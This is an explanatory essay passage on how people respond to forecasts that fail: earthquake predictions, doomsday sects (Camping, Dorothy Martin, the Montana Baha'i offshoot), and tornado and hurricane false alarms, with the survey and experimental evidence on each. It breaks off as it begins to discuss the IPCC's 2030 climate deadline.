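Five years before Browning's date, the USGS had issued a dated forecast of its own. On 5 April 1985 its director announced a more than 90% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 on the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, a tiny settlement in central California, by 1993. He added that it might reach magnitude 7. The earthquake came in September 2004, more than a decade after the forecast period ended.

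The state mailed a colour brochure to every household that a magnitude 7 earthquake would put at risk, more than 122,000 in all. For *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1990), Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar sent questionnaires to residents of three towns. Only Coalinga had recently been through a damaging earthquake. The table gives distances in miles and everything else in percent.

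| | Coalinga | Paso Robles | Taft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the expected epicentre | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Had heard of the forecast | 94 | 86 | 65 |
| Had received the brochure | 83 | 71 | 49 |
| Said their own household was inadequately prepared | 63 | 78 | 81 |
| Saw benefits from the forecast | 56 | 62 | 71 |
| Saw harm from it | 43 | 29 | 27 |

About half of those who replied had prepared in some way, mostly through easy steps such as learning what to do in an earthquake or storing supplies. Between 13% and 23% had rearranged household objects, 10–20% had bought earthquake insurance, and 7–17% had bolted their house to its foundation. These figures may be too high, because people who cared about the subject were more likely to return the questionnaire. Fewer than half of the respondents in each town remembered any given detail of the forecast correctly. Mileti and colleagues finished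 their report in December 1990, more than two years before the forecast window closed, so it doesn't cover how people reacted when the forecast failed.

The two forecasts came from very different sources, but the responses seem to have been similar in scale. A Cape Girardeau insurer charged about $47 a year to cover a brick house in 2000. If a policy cost $50 to $100 in 1990, Missouri's $22 million paid for 220,000 to 440,000 policies. That is 11–22% of the state's roughly two million households, close to the 10–20% who bought insurance in the California towns. This rough estimate depends heavily on the guessed price. Browning also forecast a much worse earthquake in a much shorter window, and either difference could have made up for his lack of qualifications.

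A source's standing still matters. In California, people were more likely to believe the forecast and act on it if they remembered hearing about it from several sources, especially official ones, if the messages agreed, and if they saw friends and neighbours preparing. Age, income and education made no difference. Missourians had most of this too. They had a geophysicist who seemed to take the date seriously, leaflets from the Red Cross and their state, National Guard drills, and neighbours with water in the garage. The experts disagreed with Browning about the date, but nearly everyone gave the same advice about what to store. Many residents told reporters they were unsure about the forecast and taking precautions "just in case".

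## End-of-the-world dates and the people who believed them

Many Missourians stored water for the earthquake Iben Browning predicted while doubting that it would come, but Harold Camping's followers seem to have had few doubts. Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian broadcaster in California, and announced that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world five months later. He arrived at the year by placing Noah's flood in 4990 BC and counting forward 7,000 years, with no year zero. He read God's seven-day warning to Noah as a hidden reference to 7,000 years, because a New Testament verse says that a day is like a thousand years to God. Family Radio advertised the date on thousands of billboards, and some followers gave up jobs or spent their savings.

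### Five dollars now or $500 after the end

People can tell a pollster that the world is about to end without risking anything, so Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, tested the belief with money. Shortly before 21 May, they offered Camping's followers a series of choices between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, when the followers expected to be in heaven. They offered the same choices to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also await Christ's return but do not set a date for it.

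Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for a few dollars more. Nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 immediately, even when the alternative was $500 four weeks later. Someone who trusted the economists to pay and didn't mind the wait would choose the $5 only if they thought they had less than a 1% chance (5/500) of being around to collect the $500. The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that the followers were just impatient or suspicious of the offer. The sample was small, with about two dozen followers and slightly more Adventists, but the gap between the groups was too large to be chance. The followers who took part may have been more committed than the average Family Radio listener.

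The 1% figure also needs care because the followers' choices don't quite measure a probability. The economists modelled faith as a "demand for beliefs", following Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet even at long odds because heaven is worth so much. A follower who feared that doubting could lose them their place in heaven might refuse $500 whatever odds they privately gave the prediction. The choices do show that the followers would give up real money to act as believers, which is much better evidence of sincerity than a poll.

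According to the NZ Herald, believers expected the event at noon on 21 May, then at 6 p.m., then at midnight, and then when the day ended in the last time zone. By Sunday morning, one of them was arguing online that God had wanted to warn people while hiding the date's true meaning. Camping said that a spiritual judgment had taken place and that the world would still end in October. After October passed, he stopped setting dates, and in 2012 he called trying to predict the date sinful. A year after the May date, his followers were still in emotional and financial distress.

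### Festinger's theory and the flood of 1954

The best-known account of such behaviour is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had posed as believers to join a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. Martin said that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. The psychologists and observers waited with the group for the saucers.

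Festinger was developing the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. They try to reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. A believer who has lost a job over a prophecy can't undo that, so it is easier to find a reason why the prophecy didn't really fail. The reason is more convincing if other people accept it, so the believer looks for converts. Festinger and his co-authors predicted that a missed date would make believers more committed and more eager to recruit if five conditions were met. Believers must be deeply convinced, have taken steps that are hard to reverse, and have support from fellow believers. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must fail beyond dispute.

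According to the book, Martin's group avoided publicity until early on 21 December. After no saucer had come, she received a message that her followers had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood, and they began telephoning newspapers. The book made the theory famous, and some New Testament scholars used the theory to explain why the first Christians preached so energetically after the crucifixion.

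### What the observers' own notes record

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. The box contains the observers' notes, telephone logs and copies of Martin's messages. Kelly concluded that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it.

*When Prophecy Fails* argues that the group recruited more after the missed date, which requires that it had recruited little before. But since the spring of 1954, Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her chief followers, sent a warning letter to fifty-odd editors. The book states that apparently none of them published it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it that September. The book also treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over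 an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, which the book counts among the signs of how little the group recruited. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant, which the book presents as a good illustration of her recruiting.

Defenders of the theory could reply that the sergeant's visit did follow a disappointment, because a promised saucer had already failed to appear by 18 December. But Martin's group had several such disappointments, and if recruiting after any of them counts as evidence, almost any burst of recruiting supports the theory.

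Kelly's evidence about the observers is more damaging, because the theory's best quotation and its key event both came after a researcher had intervened. Martin had accepted Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the missed pickup, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead told him how much he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his own doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. Her message said that God had called off the flood.

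Other observers interfered too. Elizabeth Williams got into the group by inventing a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked messages from extraterrestrials for another member. When a psychologist from Laughead's university came to check on the Laughead children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the visitor to stop investigating.

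The group broke up within weeks. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin taught for decades afterward, and the 24 volumes her later followers compiled neither describe nor defend the 1954 prophecy.

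Kelly calls this recanting, which is too strong, because Martin and Laughead reinterpreted the prophecy instead of admitting that it was wrong. Festinger expected this kind of response. Martin also kept predicting disaster, but without a date that people could check. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) opens with a message of hers from that year, in a passage that warns of winds, fires and raging floods but gives no date. Thirty years earlier, she had told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour.

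Kelly has still shown that nobody should cite the book as evidence that a missed date increases recruiting, because the group was already recruiting before the date and a researcher influenced what it did afterwards. His claim that belief died quickly is well supported for the group and the specific prophecy, but less so for the wider beliefs of its leading members.

### A reply from dissonance researchers

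QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted Psychology Today column by a dissonance researcher and Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends the theory against a New Yorker article that questioned it. The column points out that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since 1956, and that Festinger never said believers always become more committed or that the effect lasts forever. It does not mention Kelly or address his findings about the observers.

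Few of those experiments resemble a missed date. The closest one the column cites is a 1975 study in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who thought the article was true then expressed stronger belief in his divinity. But the readers decided for themselves whether to trust the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The column also defends the theory against a 2024 replication attempt in many laboratories. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's view, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a larger shift among students given more choice about writing the essay, which the replication did not find. The column argues that even the low-choice group felt fairly free to refuse. Even if the theory is right about student essays, it could be a poor guide to how a doomsday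 group behaves after its date passes.

### Do groups usually survive?

The Millerites are the classic case of a movement that survived the failure of its predicted date. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, took a verse in Daniel about 2,300 days, read the days as years, and counted from a Persian decree of 457 BC. According to a Gresham College lecture summary, his movement made its forecast in "the most modern, rational and compelling terms". He first expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844. When spring passed, a follower recalculated and arrived at 22 October, and the failure of the first date made the second more popular.

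After 22 October, which Adventists call the Great Disappointment, most Millerites drifted away or returned to their old churches. A small group decided that Miller had the right day but the wrong event, and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, now more than 20 million strong, grew out of that group. The economists who tested Camping's followers used Seventh-day Adventists, who had stopped setting dates, as their comparison group.

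Scholars disagree about how typical this is. Melton, who reviewed several cases, wrote that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because members reinterpret the event and carry on. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is that the group dies. He thinks earlier writers suffered from survivorship bias because they mostly counted groups that had lasted long enough to be studied.

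This bias can be large. Suppose 100 groups set a date, 80 collapse within a year and 20 survive. If scholars hear of every survivor but only one in ten of the groups that collapsed, they will know of 20 survivors and eight collapses. They will conclude that 71% of groups survive a missed date, when the true figure is 20%. Even the recorded cases look worse than Melton thought. According to Kelly, two of Melton's five examples of survival broke up at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

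Later observers also had trouble finding the surge in recruiting. Hardyck and Braden followed a Pentecostal group through a failed prediction of apocalypse in the early 1960s and found no surge. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, one of them about the expectations many had for 1975, found that recruiting suffered. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often groups dissolve, reinterpret the prediction or set a new date, partly because one group can do all three. Kelly finds that groups fare better when they take their date from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than from a leader's private revelations. That makes sense, because a Millerite could decide the date had been miscalculated and still trust the Bible, while Martin's followers had no authority to rely on except Martin herself.

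### Twenty dates in fifteen years

The most useful study of repeated forecasts is *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997), about a sect in Missoula, Montana, that split from the Baha'i faith. The sect's leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, announced that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity in the first hour. Between 1980 and 1995, Jensen and his deputy Neal Chase set twenty dates for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it. The study draws on four periods when researchers lived alongside the group, including a night in its fallout shelters in 1980.

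In 1980 the members met all five of Festinger's conditions. They built and stocked shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets urging the people of Missoula to prepare. After the date passed, Jensen told them to "Teach as you never have before!" and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped, and attendance at meetings fell sharply.

Jensen's next forecast was that Halley's comet would break up and strike the Earth in 1986. Members discussed it keenly at meetings, but hardly anyone prepared, and they no longer had their shelters. The night before, they held a potluck dinner at which nobody mentioned the comet, and the next morning they went to work. Chase made all eighteen forecasts in the 1990s, mostly about a nuclear bomb in New York. A few newer members stored survival gear, and twice some of them camped in parks or gardens when they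 expected earthquakes. By then, one of Jensen's strongest supporters was telling possible recruits not to "lay any stock" in Chase's predictions, and a former officer of the sect said, "I think we're immune to it now."

Jensen and Chase behaved much more as Festinger had predicted. They issued press releases before each date and again after it failed, saying variously that the event had happened spiritually, that God had granted a reprieve, or that it had all been a test of faith. When terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with conventional explosives on 26 February 1993, three months after one of his dates, Chase found a verse that allowed for "a season", which he took to mean three months. In October 1994 he claimed "a 100 percent track record". The two men had publicly staked their reputations on the dates, while ordinary members could stop preparing without announcing it.

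The sect is about the clearest example there is of a false-alarm effect from a single source, since preparation almost disappeared after the first missed date and never returned. Membership held up better. Balch and colleagues found that members who left mostly blamed doctrinal quarrels and a meddling new council, but the researchers may have accepted this explanation too readily. They formally interviewed at most nine former members, and the sect's branches in Wyoming and Arkansas had disbanded after 1980. People who left because the world had not ended were probably harder to find than people who left after an argument.

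Members also had a way to keep some of the trust they should have lost when an unqualified forecast failed. Jensen and Chase distinguished a prophecy, which came from God, from a prediction, which was their own reading of scripture and could be wrong. After a date passed, they said it had only ever been a human estimate, in effect lowering the probability they had given once they knew the outcome. From 1993 they also said this before the date, which was fairer to their listeners but made the warnings much weaker.

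### Japan, 5 July 2025

A date can also change the behaviour of many people who barely believe in it. In 1999 the manga artist Ryo Tatsuki published a book about her dreams whose cover mentioned a great disaster in March 2011. After the earthquake and tsunami that month, people began to treat the book as prophetic. A new edition in 2021 warned of a worse disaster in July 2025, and readers settled on 5 July. Tatsuki later said that the day she had a dream was not the day something would happen, but by then social media had spread the date across East Asia.

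The effect was greatest in Hong Kong, where a feng shui master had given a similar warning. Greater Bay Airlines, a Hong Kong carrier, expected to fill about 80% of its seats to Sendai over the spring holidays but filled about 40%. It then cut flights to Sendai and Tokushima. Bloomberg Intelligence, using data from the travel analysts ForwardKeys, estimated that bookings from Hong Kong to Japan had fallen by about half from the previous year, and by as much as 83% for the days around the predicted date. Japan's official count of visitors from Hong Kong was down by a third in June and by slightly more in July, although the total number of visitors to Japan rose in both months. The cancelled flights must explain a little of the fall, since they left fewer seats for people who still wanted to go.

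Bookings can fall by half even if far fewer than half of Hong Kong's travellers expect an earthquake. A family choosing between a week in Japan and a week in South Korea gives up very little by picking Korea. If the two holidays are about equally attractive, a one-in-a-thousand worry or an anxious grandmother is enough to tip the choice. People's behaviour shows how strongly they believe a forecast only when acting on it requires a substantial sacrifice. Most of these travellers gave up almost nothing, so their choices are weaker evidence of belief than those of Camping's followers, who gave up $500 to act on theirs.

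Nothing unusual struck Japan on 5 July, although a swarm of small earthquakes had been shaking a chain of southern islands for two weeks. On 30 July a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula set off tsunami warnings along Japan's Pacific coast, and some people online said the manga had been right. The earthquake came in the predicted month but 25 days late, and it did little damage in Japan, whereas the book had described an enormous wave.

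### Secular forecasters and their followers

The economists' method can also be used on non-religious forecasts. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still here in 2030. Yudkowsky is in effect paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. That is close to the rate on an ordinary loan, so someone with no fear of AI might borrow on the same terms. Camping's followers turned down a hundredfold return in four weeks, so a bet about AI would need much steeper terms to show comparable conviction.

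The difference between leaders and members in Montana probably applies more widely, since it depends on who has made public commitments and not on religion. If so, a forecaster whose date passes without a catastrophe is likely to defend the forecast while the audience quietly stops preparing, though many may still call themselves supporters. A poll that asked only whether they still agreed with the forecaster would not detect the change. The evidence comes mainly from one sect of fewer than 200 people, however, and they had built fallout shelters, which is far more than most readers of a secular forecast ever do.

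Some of the excuses that Jensen and Chase gave would be reasonable from a scientist. Chase said that he had a duty to warn people even though he might be wrong, and a volcanologist who forecast a 20% chance of an eruption could say the same. Chase's excuse was worthless because he had announced that New York would burn and mentioned the uncertainty only later. Browning's defender did the same without appealing to religion, by stretching a margin of two days to a decade. When AI forecasters change their dates, it helps to check whether they gave a probability at the start, whether they moved the date before it arrived, and what new evidence they gave.

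A missed AI date also leaves more evidence to examine. When the saucers failed to come, Martin's followers had only her word to go on. If AI has not reached a forecast level of ability by the named year, anyone can test how capable the systems are and whether they improved as fast as the forecast assumed. A forecaster who was two years early on a trend that continued deserves more trust the next time than one whose trend stopped, a distinction that people waiting in a Montana shelter could not make.

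## Tornado and hurricane warnings: what repeated false alarms do

The Montana sect heard twenty dated forecasts, all of them wrong. People in tornado-prone areas also hear many dated forecasts that turn out wrong, but from a source that is sometimes right. Weather agencies record every warning and whether the storm came, so researchers can study how people's responses vary with how often earlier warnings were false alarms.

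### How forecasters issue and score a warning

A tornado warning is a dated forecast that usually covers less than an hour. In the United States, a forecaster at a local National Weather Service office studies radar images and spotters' reports and issues a warning when a tornado seems imminent or has already formed. The warning names an area and a period and tells people to take shelter immediately. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) write in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that forecasters sometimes rely on "gut or instinct". The warning gives no probability, so people can't tell from it how unsure the forecaster may be.

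The Weather Service later checks whether a tornado touched down in the named area during the named period. Suppose that an office had this record for one year:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5 (hits) | 15 (false alarms) |
| No warning | 2 (misses) | all other quiet periods |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning, here 5 out of 7, or 71%. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) gives similar national figures of about 75% and 70%.

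An office can lower its false alarm ratio by waiting for stronger evidence, but it will miss more tornadoes. If the office in the example had held back its six weakest warnings, one of which was a hit, its false alarm ratio would have fallen to 71% (10 out of 14) and its probability of detection to 57% (4 out of 7). The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, reported that forecasters had recently adopted "a higher threshold for warning".

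A tornado cuts a narrow path, so most people in the warned area don't see a tornado even when the warning was correct. Nobody officially tells them whether a warning was a false alarm, or why, so they have to work it out from the news and from what they see out of the window.

### More deaths where false alarms are common

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Allowing for factors such as tornado strength and how much notice people had, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The ratio fell nationally over the period, which they estimated had reduced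 deaths by 4–11%.

Warnings are meant to prevent deaths, and death counts do not depend on anyone's memory. But the analysis includes no direct evidence that people ignored warnings. The false-alarm ratio may be high where tornadoes are hard to forecast, and those tornadoes may also be hard to escape. The south-eastern states, for example, have many weak, short-lived tornadoes and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. A regression can adjust for such differences only as well as its data describe them.

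Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 people in 17 counties, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. They estimated that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

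Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result. Another reason for caution is that everyone interviewed after the same event shared one false alarm ratio, so the study compares about 17 ratios rather than 804. The analysis also did not include the strength of the storm, though the events differed greatly. A tornado in the second-highest strength category hit Riley County, Kansas, while Denver had only a false alarm. If the worst storms happened to strike counties with low ratios, people there would have sheltered more whatever they thought of earlier warnings.

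Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% of the people interviewed answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings had been false. Their ratings did not predict whether they took shelter, so the actual false alarm ratio seemed to affect people who were unaware of it.

### Little sign of the effect in the South-east

Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 adults online in twelve south-eastern states in the summer of 2016 and found that the share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past tornado warning. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false alarms, and for about 30% of respondents the figure was 100%. Yet respondents guessed on average that 39% were false, and there was practically no correlation between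 their guesses and the real figures.

Lim's data are precise enough to conflict with Trainor's estimate. Trainor's estimate implies that the odds of taking protective action would be about 63% lower in a county with a false alarm ratio of 100% than in one with a ratio of 50%. For the same comparison, Lim's estimates suggest slightly higher odds, and their 95% confidence intervals allow a drop of at most 13% in one pair of surveys and 28% in the other. If the true effect is the same everywhere, it is probably much smaller than Trainor's estimate.

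Among Lim's respondents, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% said it would make them more likely to second-guess future warnings. Many must have agreed with more than one statement, since 55% also said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. These answers may not predict behavior, because they take no effort to give and most people know which answer is the responsible one.

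Respondents said they felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and much less fear. Embarrassment rose by only 0.12 on a five-point scale, and anger did not change. This is evidence against the idea that people stop responding because they feel foolish, at least when responding only meant sheltering for half an hour. People who gave up a job because of a prophecy have more reason to be embarrassed, so the finding may not apply to them.

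The reasons people gave for not acting, however, suggest a false-alarm effect. On a list of possible reasons, 868 people ticked that a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, and 459 ticked that they did not believe the alert was accurate. The first answer closely matches that effect, but it could also come from people who had learned something true about the risk to their own house or neighbourhood.

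### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor asked people what they had just done, and Lim asked them to recall a warning that could have been years old. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) asked how people would respond to a hypothetical warning. In their large regional survey, people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. When Ripberger and colleagues matched the answers to the warning archives, they found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the local record. Trainor and Lim found no such link for impressions of false alarms.

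Trust could also have affected the answers about accuracy. Someone who dislikes government agencies may call their warnings inaccurate without knowing how often they are wrong. Trainor's interviews fit this explanation. People who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, while the county's actual false alarm ratio made no difference to how common people thought they were.

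Lim and colleagues were puzzled to find that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning. The odds rose by about 1% for each extra percentage point in the perceived false alarm rate. One possible explanation is that acting on warnings makes people notice false alarms. Someone who takes two children to the basement and hears only rain is more likely to remember the false alarm than a neighbour who slept through the siren. If so, perceived false alarms are a poor measure of how false alarms affect behaviour, because they are partly a result of that behaviour.

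Actual false-alarm ratios avoid this problem, but it is hard to see how a ratio that people don't know could change what they do. People may be copying each other. In a county with many false alarms, fewer neighbours may go indoors when the siren sounds, and newcomers may pick up the habit without learning the reason for it. None of the studies covered here tested this.

The evidence suggests a modest false-alarm effect that varies from place to place. The casualty figures are hard to dismiss, but most people in these surveys still trusted warnings. Lim and colleagues concluded that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it. Simmons and Sutter's results don't clearly support that. They found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size on casualties, and that the Weather Service therefore could not save lives by accepting more false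 alarms to improve detection, or the reverse.

### Hurricanes that hit somewhere else

Hurricane warnings are much harder to follow than tornado warnings, because people may have to leave home for days. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, about two months apart, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents outside shops in two coastal towns (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). Of these residents, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, which was the stronger storm. About three-quarters had made the same decision both times.

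Asked about the next hurricane, 48% said leaving would depend on things such as the storm's strength and path, and 21% said they would stay. Only a few of those who planned to stay mentioned the false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% had stayed for both storms in 1996.

In *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, Dow and Cutter (2000) followed 123 residents of Horry County, in the north of the state, through six storms that threatened the coast but missed it.

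| Storm | Date | Peak wind (mph) | Evacuated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38 |
| Fran | Aug–Sept 1996 | 121 | 46 |
| Bonnie | Aug 1998 | 115 | 44 |
| Dennis | Aug–Sept 1999 | 104 | 17 |
| Floyd | Sept 1999 | 155 | 84 |
| Irene | Oct 1999 | 109 | 7 |

Evacuation followed the strength of the storm much more closely than the number of earlier misses. Bertha and Bonnie had the same peak wind, and slightly more people left for Bonnie, although two hurricanes had already missed them. After four near misses, more than four-fifths left for Floyd, the strongest of the six. The only hint of a false-alarm effect is that fewer people left for Irene than for Dennis, although Irene's winds were slightly stronger. Irene came a month after the Floyd evacuation, when driving 100 miles on the interstate sometimes took more than 15 hours, so people may have stayed to avoid the traffic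 rather than because they doubted the forecast.

These 123 people were probably more willing to evacuate than most. They had agreed to take part in repeated surveys, and in a random telephone survey about Floyd only 62% of Horry County residents had left. The comparison between storms is still useful because it follows the same people, although they reported their 1996 actions two years afterward.

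False alarms may have reduced trust in officials more than trust in hurricane forecasts. When Dow asked people to name their most reliable source, 15–18% chose the Weather Channel, a cable station, and only 6–8% chose the governor's office. Among people who said their next evacuation decision would "depend," fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow concluded that officials had lost much of their credibility, but she had no measure from before the false alarms. Residents may instead have preferred a source that showed them the storm's track and strength. Two decades later, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Complacency Isn't the Only Reason People Don't Evacuate for Hurricanes*, officials estimated that only 15–40% of residents had left Horry County's evacuation zones for Hurricane Dorian.

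Hurricane false alarms may do little damage because people can see why they happened. South Carolinians watched Fran approach for days, then saw it hit their neighbours, so they knew the danger had been real. Mackie expected people to forgive false alarms in this situation. People get no such explanation when a tornado warning expires without a tornado. When Trainor's interviewers asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable forecast that had not come true, but 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them suspected forecasters of lying.

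### What a stated probability did in the laboratory

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, because surveys can't assign people to places with more or fewer false alarms. Students played a road maintenance manager deciding whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and not salting cost $5,000 if the roads froze, so salting was worth the money when the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid told most of the students whether to salt, and some of those students also saw the probability of frost. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

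The experimenters varied the false alarm ratio by changing how likely frost had to be before the aid advised salting. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results for the 354 students in the analysis. The table gives the students' trust on a six-point scale and the expected cost of their decisions per night.

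| Aid advised salting if chance of frost was at least | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights it advised salting | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| False alarm ratio | 68% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Freezing nights it missed | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Trust, advice alone | 2.29 | 2.42 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| Trust, advice and probability | 2.38 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| Cost per night, advice alone | $1,084 | $1,050 | $1,033 | $1,042 |
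| Cost per night, advice and probability | $1,028 | $991 | $994 | $997 |

Students generally trusted the aid more as false alarms became rarer, but they followed its advice most at the two middle settings. The 40% setting produced the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students said they trusted the aid at this setting, but its advice had no influence on their choices, which were much like the control group's.

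The false-alarm effect was small. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" to people's failure to heed warnings. Students followed the advice less at the 10% setting than at 20%. Moving from 20% to 30%, a change a weather office could realistically make, had no reliable effect on trust, compliance or decisions.

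Stating the probability helped more. At the 20% setting, it made students follow the advice more often and saved them about $59 a night. Students who saw only the advice did worse than if they had salted every night, which would have cost $1,000. Those who also saw the probability did about as well as that. The best possible strategy would have cost $920.

The evidence that stating a probability protects trust is weaker. Averaged over all four settings, it raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but trust stayed in the lower half of the scale. In students' ratings at the end of each simulated month, shown in the table, the gain was about 0.4 points at the 20% and 40% settings but less than 0.1 at the other two. In their nightly ratings, the gain was about a third of a point at every setting on nights when they followed the advice. On nights when they went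 against it, the gain was smaller, and there was none at the 30% setting. These results suggest that people trust a source somewhat more when it states its uncertainty, but there is no clear sign that the gain depends on how often the source has raised false alarms. This fits what Bolton and Katok found about flat advice.

Giving probabilities also had a drawback. In LeClerc's earlier version of the task, the penalty was higher, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance sounds small, even when the potential loss justifies acting. Someone who warns honestly of an unlikely catastrophe may therefore keep more trust by giving the probability, but prompt less preparation.

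### How far the weather evidence reaches

Storm warnings are frequent and local, and people can check them by the next morning. The average respondent in Lim's surveys lived in a county that had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, of which roughly 11 were false alarms and one or two were followed by a tornado. Most importantly, some warnings are right, and even people whom a storm has missed have seen the damage on television or in the next county.

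In the trust calculation used earlier for a single missed date, one correct forecast can outweigh several false alarms. Suppose a listener again gives a source a 50% chance of being well informed. The source then forecasts a 25% chance for each of four separate events that would otherwise have a 10% chance. If three forecasts fail and one comes true, the false alarm ratio is 75%, but trust still rises to about 59%. If all four fail, trust falls to about 33%.

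A warning of a unique catastrophe cannot earn trust this way, because it can be proved right only by the catastrophe itself. The closest parallel may be Carnation, a town in Washington State, where a dam-failure siren repeatedly went off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would wait and try to find out whether it was real, though she knew this was probably wrong. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. The parallel is limited, because the siren malfunctioned while a forecaster makes a judgment, and one town's experience is an anecdote. But like the Montana sect, the residents had heard only false alarms and had begun to ignore them.

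Taking shelter from a tornado also takes little time. From 1996 to 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. That is less than one hour per person, so people can easily take shelter even if they expect nothing to happen. A small loss of trust is more likely to change people's decisions when a precaution is more burdensome. The tornado studies could therefore understate the effect of false alarms on burdensome precautions, although the Horry County residents who left home for Floyd after four misses are evidence against a large effect.

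## Climate deadlines such as "twelve years left"

The best-known climate deadline runs until 2030, and the people who repeat it don't agree on what will happen then. A tornado warning, by contrast, expires within the hour, and its meaning is clear. The climate deadline dates from October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, reported on what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C.

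### Two results with the same year in them

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC's report on the 1.5°C limit contained a forecast and a condition, both of which mentioned 2030.

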